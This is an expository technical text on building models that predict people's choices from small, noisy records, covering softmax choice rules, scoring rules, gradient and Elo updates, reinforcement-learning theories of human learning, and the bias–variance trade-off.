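# Learning to predict human decisions from small, noisy records of choices

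## The task of predicting what a person will choose

A decision proxy is a model trained on records of people's choices to predict what a person or group would choose in a new case. For example, a purchasing manager has chosen between two suppliers' offers twenty times, and a software assistant has logged each choice. In every pair, one offer was cheaper and the other promised faster delivery, and the manager paid extra for speed fourteen times. In the twenty-first pair, offer A costs €1,150 and arrives in three days, while offer B costs €1,000 and arrives in eight. The manager is on a long flight and both offers expire tonight, so the assistant has to act on a prediction of which one the manager would pick.

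Each of the twenty entries is a choice record, which consists of the options offered, the circumstances, and the option taken. The circumstances are usually recorded in the least detail. A log may include the date and the budget code but omit that a production line stood idle that week, which was the whole reason for paying extra.

For the new pair, the proxy outputs a probability, say 0.73 for offer A. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, similarly define the task as learning a function that takes a choice problem and returns the probability of each option. The function is judged by its error on problems outside the training set. The assistant needs the probability because an answer of "A" alone would not distinguish a manager who would almost certainly take the fast offer from one who is almost as likely to take the other. It may be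 sensible to place the order for the first manager and let the offers lapse for the second.

### Why predict when one could ask

Asking is more complicated when the manager is not always free. One person may now oversee several AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks on someone's behalf), whose questions compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period, so a question an agent could have settled alone may delay one that only the person can settle. The agents can also search old records for a missing detail, such as the longest delivery time the manager accepts, and whatever a successful search finds is assumed to be correct. A decision proxy is for the cases in between, where no old order states the answer but many old choices give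 evidence about it, and its answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

Some designs use a proxy to decide whether to ask the user a question. The household robot in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) starts with several hypotheses about its user's preferences. For each hypothesis, a language model plays a user with those preferences and answers the question the robot is considering. The robot uses these predicted answers to estimate the value of asking.

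AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more extreme arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a heavily biased coin, for which Christiano suggests a 0.001% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a person; otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that. One overseer could then cover many machines and spend hours on the few cases that arrive. At that rate, though, a million decisions produce only about ten human answers. Christiano expects a sophisticated predictor to make up for this by using other knowledge, since anyone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess the response to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system might have to consult people regularly and share the answers across many similar machines.

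### The choice, the preference and the considered choice

The proxy's target, "what the manager would pick", could mean the choice the manager will make, the preference behind that choice, or the choice the manager would endorse on reflection.

Models that predict choices can do so without any assessment of whether the choices are good. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists call such models "reduced-form" and that machine learning researchers speak of imitation learning. These models summarise behaviour, including habits and slips. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a predictor of human actions a forward model. Such a model may be enough for an engineer who only needs to anticipate what the people around a machine will do.

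The preference becomes important when a new case lies outside the range of the record. If the manager treats a day's delay as a €50 cost, the same figure can be used to price an offer with six-week delivery, even if none of the twenty pairs contained one. In a larger example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour shows little of what buyers would do under a low tax, so economists estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to compute the response. Ho and Griffiths use the term "inverse model" for inferring beliefs and goals from actions. An inverse model uses a forward model, which predicts actions from beliefs and goals, so a mistake about how people choose leads to a mistake about what they want.

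The word "preference" is too ambiguous to help much here. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), it can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. A disposition to choose is hardly distinct from the choice itself, and an all-things-considered judgement is close to what the person would endorse on reflection.

Economists have long studied the gap between what people choose and what they would endorse. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, we can take the choice at face value, but when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, the choice may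 mainly reflect confusion about the risk.

Beshears and colleagues also give an example in which the same person has two sets of revealed preferences. An investment lowers her well-being by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 units one period later, and she gives half weight to everything in the future. When she considers the investment in advance, both the loss and the gain get half weight, so the total is −2 + 3 = +1 and she plans to invest. On the day itself, the loss counts in full, so the total is −4 + 3 = −1 and she does not invest. A proxy trained on her plans and another trained on her actions will therefore make opposite predictions, each accurate for the kind of record it was trained on.

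Designers of an AI system that acts on people's behalf have to decide which preferences it should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares following revealed preferences with following informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if rational and informed. Data on revealed preferences exist, but people make choices that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and people with few opportunities may learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same objection, noting that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value by it. Informed preferences avoid many of these errors but require a corrective filter over the observed choices, and Gabriel accepts that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. What a person endorses on reflection can also depend on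 when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end.

The twenty purchase records can therefore directly test the proxy's predictions of only one of the three targets, the manager's choices. Drawing conclusions from these records about the manager's preference, or about what the manager would stand by, also requires an assumption about how these relate to the choices.

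### One person or a population

Suppose 100 purchasing managers choose between offers A and B, and 64 take A, the faster one. A proxy for the population's choice rate is exactly right if it returns 0.64. That rate could arise because every manager mildly prefers speed and would take A about 64% of the time, or just as easily because 64 managers always pay for speed and 36 never do.

The difference is large for the one manager on the flight. A prediction of 0.64 is the best possible if all managers are alike, but it is poor for every one of them if they divide into two camps. In that case, a handful of the manager's own records would justify a prediction close to 0 or 1. A model can therefore predict choice rates almost perfectly and still be of little use for predicting individual choices. However, individual records are scarce, so a proxy for one person often has to rely on other people's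 choices, which are evidence about this manager only to the extent that managers resemble each other.

### Where choice noise comes from

The manager might answer differently if offered the same pair again next month. Choice noise is variation in a person's choices that the recorded circumstances do not explain. *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025) treats this randomness as a normal feature of choice experiments, with several possible explanations.

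Some of the noise in choice records comes from inattention, as when a manager clicks on the top offer without reading the other. Some comes from mood, which may differ between a calm morning and a bad afternoon, and some from indifference. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that when several options tie for best, rational choice theory allows any of them and gives no rule for picking one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds the case of two options that are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. In a log, an arbitrary pick between such options looks just like a firm preference. The household-robot study's prompt for the simulated user instructs a user with flexible preferences to choose arbitrarily and also tell the robot that other options would be fine, but ordinary choice records don't include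 such remarks.

Noise also comes from circumstances that nobody recorded, like the idle production line. In economists' treatment of these, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the decision may involve no chance for the chooser, because A was the better offer given everything the manager knew. It looks random to an observer who sees only part of that information. A more detailed log reduces this noise, but no amount of detail will predict an arbitrary pick between equally good offers. Differences between people add more noise when a model pools their records without tracking who made each choice. In the divided population above, every manager is perfectly consistent, but the pooled choices still look like tosses of a biased coin.

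*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) stresses that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, through persistent false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time, so not every odd choice should be treated as noise. A manager who wrongly believes that one supplier always ships late will avoid that supplier every time, and more records will only make the avoidance look more like a preference.

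### The softmax rule

A proxy that assigns a value to each option needs a way to turn values into probabilities. The most common one is the softmax rule, under which an option's chance of being chosen rises with the exponential of its value:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of option $i$, the sum runs over all the options on offer, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the choice is to value. With two options the formula reduces to the logistic rule, in which only the difference in value counts:

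$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v_A - v_B)}}$$

Suppose the proxy has learned that each €100 of price subtracts one unit of value and each day of waiting subtracts half a unit. Offer A is then worth −11.5 − 1.5 = −13 and offer B −10 − 4 = −14. The difference is 1, so with $\beta$ = 1 the manager chooses A with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73. At $\beta$ = 0 the values don't affect the choice and the probability is 0.50. At $\beta$ = 3 it is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. Helzner uses $\beta$ to measure how closely someone's choices track their values, separately from what those values are.

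The rule is also called multinomial logit in economics and Boltzmann rationality in AI research. Rawat and Rust derive it from a chooser who always takes the option with the highest total value, part of which the observer cannot see. If the unseen parts are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the probability that an option has the highest total value is exactly the softmax expression, and $\beta$ is one divided by the scale of the unseen part. The formula therefore describes the effect of unrecorded circumstances rather well, but it describes the effect of a persistent false belief badly.

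The formula also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Adding an offer C identical to B in price and delivery lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.58, although one would expect C to take choices from B and leave A's probability unchanged.

### Scoring the predictions

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the choice the person made. If the proxy gives A a probability of 0.73, the log loss is 0.31 if the manager chooses A and 1.31 if the manager chooses B. A prediction of 0.50 has a log loss of 0.69 whichever option the manager chooses. The penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit, and a prediction of 0.99 that turns out wrong has a log loss of 4.6.

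Log loss therefore penalizes exaggerated confidence heavily. If the true probability of A is 0.73, a proxy that returns 0.73 has an average log loss of 0.58, and one that returns 0.99 averages 1.25. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes as one where the perfect probabilistic forecast achieves the best expected score.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between predicted and observed choice rates. If the proxy predicts 0.73 and 64 of 100 managers take A, the squared gap is 0.0081. If it predicts 0.40 on a second pair and the observed rate is 0.45, the squared gap is 0.0025, and the MSE over both pairs is 0.0053. The same calculation applied to single choices, with 1 or 0 in place of the rate, is called the Brier score. It is also proper, and the score for a single yes/no prediction can't exceed 1. Brier scores on single choices are typically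 much larger than MSEs on choice rates. A prediction of 0.73 scores 0.07 if the manager takes A and 0.53 if not, so it would average 0.20 even if 0.73 were the true probability. The two measures are therefore not comparable, and either one is hard to interpret without the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how variable the choices are.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a proxy assigns a probability of 0.80 to its predicted option on 200 occasions and the person chooses that option on 150 of them, the observed frequency is 0.75 and the gap is 0.05. Expected calibration error, one of the measures in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), summarises these gaps across the range of predictions.

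Good calibration alone is easy to get. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classification models, notes that uninformative probabilities can also have a small calibration error. Suppose the manager takes the fast offer 90% of the time for urgent parts and 50% of the time for routine ones, and the two come up equally often. A proxy that always predicts 0.70 is perfectly calibrated. A proxy that predicts 0.90 for urgent parts and 0.50 for routine ones is also perfectly calibrated, but it is better because it distinguishes the two cases. Its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the constant prediction, and lower scores are better. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that the score is the sum of a calibration part, which is zero for both proxies here, and a refinement part, which is lower when the forecasts separate the cases better.

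### Kinds of evidence

A model can fit accidents in the choices it learned from (overfitting), so these scores mean little on those choices. Researchers therefore use held-out tests, which score the model on choices, problems, people or tasks kept out of its training. Prediction contests withhold choice problems, and entrants mostly predict population rates. With language models trained on many pooled experiments, researchers can withhold whole tasks. They also compare "digital twins", language models given one person's past answers, with that same person. Studies of moral judgement, such as who should receive a donated kidney, examine choices where what people would endorse on reflection matters a great deal. Mathematical proofs need no test data, since they concern what even unlimited records could reveal about preferences. Separate research on reward models, which learn from human comparisons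 to score an AI system's outputs, examines what happens to a proxy's accuracy once a system optimises against it.

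## How a proxy learns from its prediction errors

If a proxy gives offer A a probability of 0.73 and the manager takes offer B, the prediction error for A is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73. Most proxies learn by changing their weights in proportion to such errors. For a choice between two options, this update follows from the logistic rule and log loss.

### The update for two options

The proxy describes offers by two features, days saved and money saved in hundreds of euros. If offer A arrives two days sooner than offer B and costs €100 more, the feature difference, A minus B, is $x = (2, -1)$. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum $z = w \cdot x = 2w_1 - w_2$ is the difference in value between the offers. The weights already include the sensitivity $\beta$, so the logistic rule gives the probability of choosing A as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

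Let $y$ be 1 if the manager takes A and 0 if the manager takes B. The log loss is then

$$L = -\left[\, y \ln p + (1-y) \ln (1-p) \,\right]$$

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest. By the chain rule, it is the product of how the loss changes with $p$, how $p$ changes with $z$, and how $z$ changes with the weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)} \times p(1-p) \times x = (p-y)\,x$$

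A step against the gradient lowers the loss, which gives the update

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(y - p)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) includes the same derivation under the model's statistical name, logistic regression.

The cancellation of $p(1-p)$ helps the proxy learn from confident mistakes. Squared error would leave that factor in the gradient, so a proxy that gave A a probability of 0.99 when the manager took B would barely learn from its mistake, since 0.99 × 0.01 is about 0.01. Under log loss, the same mistake produces an almost maximal correction.

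### What one noisy choice does

With both weights at zero, the prediction for the pair is 0.50. Suppose the manager takes A and the step size is 0.5. The error is 0.5, so the weights become (0.5, −0.25). The value difference is then 1.25, which raises the prediction for the same pair to 0.78.

A week later the same pair comes up and the manager chooses B, perhaps by clicking on the wrong line. The error is −0.78, so the weights move to (−0.28, 0.14) and the prediction falls to 0.33. The record contains one choice of each offer, so 0.50 would fit it best, but the proxy now predicts that B is more likely because B was chosen last. If the same two choices had come in the opposite order, the prediction would have ended at 0.67.

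The effect extends to other pairs. After the first choice, the weight on money saved was −0.25, so for two offers with the same delivery date the proxy would have given the cheaper one a probability of only 0.44, even though the manager had shown no liking for higher prices. This happens because the update changes the weight of every feature on which the options differ, and a single choice isn't enough to establish that the manager chose A for its speed and despite its price.

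Smaller steps reduce the swings but also slow learning. With a step size of 0.05, the two choices move the prediction to 0.53 and then back to 0.50, but a manager who really prefers A would have to choose it 15 times in a row before the prediction reached 0.78.

Averaging removes the dependence on order. If the proxy computes both errors before it changes any weights, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel and the prediction stays at 0.50.

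Several passes over the record help only if the steps are small enough. With a step size of 0.5, repeated passes over these two choices leave the prediction swinging permanently between 0.29 and 0.71. The average prediction is 0.50, as it should be, but the proxy predicts 0.29 just before each choice of A and 0.71 just before each choice of B. Its average log loss is 1.23, against 0.69 for a constant prediction of 0.50. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows more generally that updates with a constant step size can shrink the average gradient to zero, making predictions unbiased in the long run, even while the weights keep moving around their best values. For example, on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of language models' answers, each model's average predicted win rate approaches its actual win rate.

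When the record is one-sided, extra passes cause a different problem by making the prediction too extreme. If the only record is the first choice of A, ten passes with a step size of 0.5 bring the prediction to 0.96, and further passes push it ever closer to 1. Penalising large weights (regularisation) limits this.

### Elo ratings

Chess federations have used the same update for decades. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the predicted chance of winning. After a game between A and B, the ratings change as follows:

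$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(y-p), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - K(y-p)$$

The Elo update is the logistic update with one weight per player. For a game between A and B, the feature difference is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for everyone else, and $K$ is the step size. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) notes that the winner's rating rises in proportion to the predicted probability that the winner would lose.

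The purchasing assistant could rate suppliers in this way, treating each choice as a game that the chosen supplier wins. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a supplier rated 1600 has a 0.64 chance of being chosen over one rated 1500. With $K$ = 32, the higher-rated supplier gains 11.5 points if the manager chooses it and loses 20.5 if not. These ratings are easy to maintain, but they don't include why the manager prefers a supplier, so they don't help with a new one.

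*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes each Elo update as a single gradient step based only on the latest game. This is exactly true only for the logistic version, the one generally used today. Elo originally used the normal distribution, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that that version's update was not a true gradient step.

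Elo ratings have the same weakness as the proxy in the two-choice example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a large $K$ makes the ratings adapt quickly but also makes them noisy, and that the ratings depend on the order of the games. When the full history is available, it recommends fitting all the games at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning. One can show how uncertain Elo ratings are by redrawing the games at random 1,000 times, recomputing the ratings each time, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95%.

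### Passing the error back through a neural network

A weighted sum can't represent a manager who pays for speed only up to a point. A neural network can, because it puts intermediate units between the features and the value. The smallest case has one such unit, with output $h = \tanh(a \cdot x)$, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The value difference is $z = u h$, and the chain rule gives two updates:

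$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,(y-p)\,h, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(y-p)\,u\,(1-h^2)\,x$$

The output weight $u$ follows the same rule as before, with $h$ in place of the feature difference. The update for the weights $a$ first passes the error back through the network, multiplying it by $u$, which measures how much the unit affected the prediction, and by $1-h^2$, which measures how much the unit could still respond to a change in its input.

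For example, let $a$ = (0.1, −0.1), $u$ = 1 and the step size be 0.5. For the pair above, $h$ is 0.29 and the prediction is 0.57. If the manager takes B, the error is −0.57. The output weight drops to 0.92, and the error that reaches the unit is −0.57 × 1 × 0.92 = −0.52, where 1 is the old output weight and 0.92 is the unit's slope. That moves $a$ to (−0.42, 0.16), and the prediction falls to 0.33. This drop of 0.24 is close to the change of 0.28 that the first choice caused in the simple proxy, and a large network has many more weights that a single noisy choice can disturb. A deeper network repeats the same multiplication layer by layer, a procedure called backpropagation that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986.

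### Widrow–Hoff, Rescorla–Wagner and Q-learning

The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published an error-correcting rule in 1960 for training adaptive circuits:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x$$

This learning rule is gradient descent on squared error. It predicts with the weighted sum, without applying the logistic function, so the prediction can fall below 0 or exceed 1. This is harmless when predicting a quantity such as a price but awkward when predicting a probability.

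In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed almost the same rule as a theory of how animals learn. Each signal, such as a light or a tone, has a strength $V_i$ as a predictor of food. After a trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the outcome, the sum runs over the signals present, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the light already predicts the food perfectly, the error is zero, and a tone added later gains no strength however often it sounds before the food arrives. Psychologists had observed this effect, known as blocking, and theories based on simple pairing of events could not explain it. When each option is learned about separately, the rule reduces to

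$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward from an option and $r$ is the reward received.

Some choices pay off later. A trial order with a new supplier may be a nuisance now and lead to a discount next year. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, handles this by adding the value of the best next step to the reward:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

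Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ the discount factor on future value. Suppose the trial order has a current value of 1, brings an immediate reward of −1, and leads to a situation with a value of 4. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 1.6, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the order's value from 1 to 1.8.

Rawat and Rust give conditions under which Q-learning reaches the correct values. The learner has to keep trying every action in every situation, and the learning rate has to shrink at a pace that makes the sum of the rates infinite but the sum of their squares finite. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements on the sums. Models of people usually keep the learning rate constant, so their estimates never settle completely but can keep adjusting as suppliers get better or worse.

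### The proxy's errors and the person's errors

The logistic update describes how the proxy learns, while the Rescorla–Wagner rule and Q-learning often serve as theories of how the person learns. The proxy's error is the manager's choice minus the predicted probability, whereas the manager's error, if the theory is right, is the result of an order minus the result the manager expected.

Suppose the manager tries a new supplier, the goods arrive early, and the manager orders there again. A proxy with fixed preferences treats the second order as more evidence that the manager liked the supplier from the start. A proxy that models the manager as learning from prediction errors can attribute the second order to the early delivery, and it will also predict a drop in orders after a late one.

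A researcher can use either rule without the other. The purchasing proxy above learns from errors but treats the manager's preferences as fixed. Conversely, they can assume that people learn from errors and find the best learning rate by trying every value on a grid.

### Estimating learning rate and choice sensitivity

The simplest learning model has two parameters for each person, the learning rate $\alpha$ and the sensitivity $\beta$ of the softmax rule. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, start from this model and fit it by maximum likelihood. Fitting starts with a guess at both parameters and sets all expected rewards to their starting values. It then goes through the record in order, and at each choice it computes the probability the model gave to the option taken, then updates that option's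 value with the reward the person received. A search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ finds the pair with the smallest total log loss.

The learning rate and the sensitivity are hard to tell apart in a short record. Suppose someone takes an option for the first time and gets a reward of 1, while the other option is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the chosen option's value rises from 0 to 0.3. Multiplying that by a sensitivity of 5 gives 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.82 that the person will choose it again. A learning rate of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 2.5 also give 1.5 and 0.82. After this one reward, the proxy therefore makes the same prediction for a slow learner who chooses consistently and a fast learner who chooses erratically.

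After a second reward of 1, the values are 0.51 and 0.84, and the predictions are 0.93 and 0.89. The predictions are so close that, if the slow learner is the true one, it would take nearly 400 choices at this point, on average, to make that explanation 20 times as likely as the other.

A disappointment is far more informative. If the third reward is 0, the values fall to 0.36 and 0.34, and the predictions are 0.86 and 0.70. About 44 choices at that point would be enough to give the same strength of evidence. A log of purchases from a reliable supplier contains few disappointments, and the assistant should not arrange late deliveries to create more.

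Experimenters can choose the sequence of rewards. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to design reward sequences that would tell simulated learners apart. For two otherwise identical learners with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the best sequence had long blocks in which one option was rewarded, then both, then only the other. It also omitted a single reward, at the same trial in all ten runs of the algorithm. The blocks changed when the two learners' choice probabilities had become similar. For pairs with faster learning, the algorithm produced the same pattern on a shorter timescale.

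### Good news and bad news

Many models give a person two learning rates, one for positive errors and one for negative errors:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha^{+}(r-Q) \ \text{ if } r > Q, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha^{-}(r-Q) \ \text{ if } r < Q$$

If a supplier delivers on time half the time, a manager with learning rates of 0.3 for good news and 0.1 for bad news will come to expect on-time delivery about 75% of the time. With the rates reversed, the expectation settles around 25%. More experience doesn't correct either error, because the learning rule produces it.

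Forgetting the value of the option not taken can look like optimism, the tendency to learn more from rewards than from their absence. Suppose two options are each worth 0.5, the person has a single learning rate of 0.2, and the value of the option not taken fades by a tenth. After a reward, the chosen option is worth 0.60 and the other 0.45, a gap of 0.15 in favour of the chosen option. After no reward, the values are 0.40 and 0.45, a gap of 0.05 in favour of the other option. An optimist who forgets nothing, with learning rates of 0.3 after a reward and 0.1 after no reward, would show the same gaps, so the two learners can't be told apart on that trial.

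This ambiguity also arises with real data. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and revise candidate models as short programs. In one dataset, 386 people chose among three options for 90 trials. One option paid off 80% of the time, the others 20%, and the good option changed every 15 trials. The standard model had separate learning rates for good and bad news. The best program used one learning rate and let the values of unchosen options decay, and it fitted people whose data were not used in the search better than the standard model did. The two models predict different behavior after the good option changes. If forgetting is the cause, people should be slower to return to a newly good option the longer they have gone without choosing it.

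Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* but reached a different answer. In their two-option task, people also saw what the unchosen option would have paid. The standard model had four learning rates, for good and bad news about the chosen and the unchosen option. The best generated program kept the asymmetry between good and bad news for chosen options, and added forgetting and a separate memory for missed rewards. On average, it scored only slightly better than the standard model. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but an estimated bias towards good news depends on whether the model also allows for forgetting.

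### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery checks whether estimates like these are meaningful. Researchers choose parameter values, simulate choices with them, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the original values. The simulated record should have the same length and rewards as the real one, because accurate recovery from 1,000 trials does not show that 20 trials are enough.

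This check is needed even when a model fits well because, as Kwon and colleagues point out, several combinations of parameters can produce indistinguishable choices. Their system therefore looks for parameters whose estimates are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to remove or merge them. It also estimates each person's parameters from only the first half of their trials, which is 45 choices in the 90-trial dataset. Even if all 45 were like the choice after the first reward above, the estimated product of learning rate and sensitivity would have a standard error of about 0.39, against a true value of 1.5, and estimating the two separately would be even harder.

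Researchers can test the recovery of whole models in the same way. Eckstein and colleagues simulated choices from each of their models and could generally identify which one had produced them, because the less flexible models could not imitate the more flexible ones. Éltető and colleagues tried to recover the structure of two simulated learners, one of them a Q-learner, without being told the form of the rule. Over runs of 100 rounds of experiments, recovering that structure took 5 to 10 times fewer experiments with designed sequences than with random ones.

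Flexible models need more data than ordinary cognitive models. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) tested networks of one to four units that carry an internal state from one trial to the next. On simulated learners, these networks predicted choices as well as the model that had generated them. On real animals, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform ordinary cognitive models, and did worse than those models with fewer trials. To reduce the number of trials needed, the researchers trained a large network on data from all subjects, then trained a small network for each subject to match the large network's probabilities. For one representative mouse, this reduced the number from 3,000 to 350.

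All these tests show only that a method works on the kind of learner the researchers simulated, and a real manager may learn differently.

### Update rules found from choice data

Since 2025, several groups have tried to infer the person's update rule from choices instead of assuming one. The tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues revealed patterns that the standard models lacked. In one monkey, the learning rate depended on how strong the current preference was. When an option went unrewarded, its value also drifted towards that of the alternative, rather than towards zero as in standard forgetting. Adding this drift to an ordinary learning model made it perform almost as well as the network, which is good evidence that the pattern was real.

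Eckstein and colleagues tested how much of the standard rule is worth keeping. In their task, 862 people repeatedly chose among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best hand-built model, with six parameters, predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been trained on, compared with 25% for guessing. They then replaced its update equations with neural networks that could learn any rule from the same inputs. Accuracy rose only to 60.8%, and the learned value update was nearly a straight line, as in the original model.

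Changing the inputs to the update improved accuracy more. Accuracy reached 65.4% when the update could also depend on the values of the other options, and 68.3% with a flexible memory of past rewards and choices, the same as an unrestricted recurrent network. The most accurate of these hybrid models converts each reward directly into a value, depending on the rewards that came before it, without computing a reward prediction error. The classic rule therefore seems to be about the best of its type for this task, but a single running value per option leaves out much of what people remember. These results are based on more than 600,000 choices, and the flexible network's advantage shrank with less training data.

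LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, avoided the confusion with choice sensitivity by asking people for their expectations directly. Participants watched a factory produce 100 phones and after each one stated the chance that the next would work. An algorithm then searched for a short equation for the change in the stated expectation. Among the 455 people in the first study, it found

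$$\Delta Q = 0.11\,r - 0.24\,Q^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. Under this rule, expectations stop rising at about 0.68 even if every phone works. The equation explained 20% of the variation in the changes, compared with 14% for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. People whose expectations were above the limit did tend to lower them after seeing a working phone, which Rescorla–Wagner rules out. Careless answers could explain part of that, since an accidentally high answer is usually followed by a lower one. However, when the researchers built the new rule into existing models of more complex tasks, it predicted better in eight of nine published datasets.

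Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, combined a language model with an evolutionary search and found programs that beat the best hand-built models for each of three species. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a program search that rewards simplicity as well as fit, so that scientists can read the result. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* keeps more of the traditional structure. It assumes that an animal chooses by a weighted sum of features, much as the purchasing proxy does, and uses a neural network to learn only how the weights change from trial to trial.

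Program search can also produce programs that cheat. Kwon and colleagues normally reject any program whose predictions depend on the choice it is supposed to predict, on later events or on random numbers. In one experiment, they switched off both this check and the removal of redundant parameters. Of the accepted programs, 17.8% then gave different outputs for identical inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. The average score appeared to improve greatly, from 221 to 158 (lower is better), but it varied widely from run to run.

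## Overfitting, bias and noise when choices are few

Suppose the manager takes the faster offer for a certain kind of part 70% of the time, and a proxy has to estimate that rate from five recorded choices. Another five choices would have led to another estimate, so the proxy's method has to work well on average over all the records the manager might have produced. If $q$ is the true rate, $\hat q$ the estimate and $y$ a new choice (1 for the faster offer, 0 for the other), the expected squared error is

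$$E[(y-\hat q)^2] = q(1-q) + (E[\hat q]-q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is irreducible noise, which remains even if the proxy knows the true rate. The next term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true rate. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)$, measures how much the estimate changes from one record to another. For five choices and a true rate of 0.70, three simple proxies compare as follows:

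| Prediction | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of fast choices | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.0420 | 0.2520 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 | 0.2305 |

A proxy that makes no use of the manager's record does slightly better here than one that predicts with the observed share, and a compromise between the two does better than either. With 20 choices, the variance of the observed share drops to 0.0105 and its expected error to 0.2205, which makes it the best of the three.

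Overfitting is mostly a problem of variance. A model with many weights can represent almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but it also fits chance patterns in the record. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, point out that a simple model can explain a small dataset better than a complex one even when the complex model generated the data. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026) estimates shoppers' preferences store by store and notes that when a store has few sales, small changes in the data can change which products the model recommends stocking.

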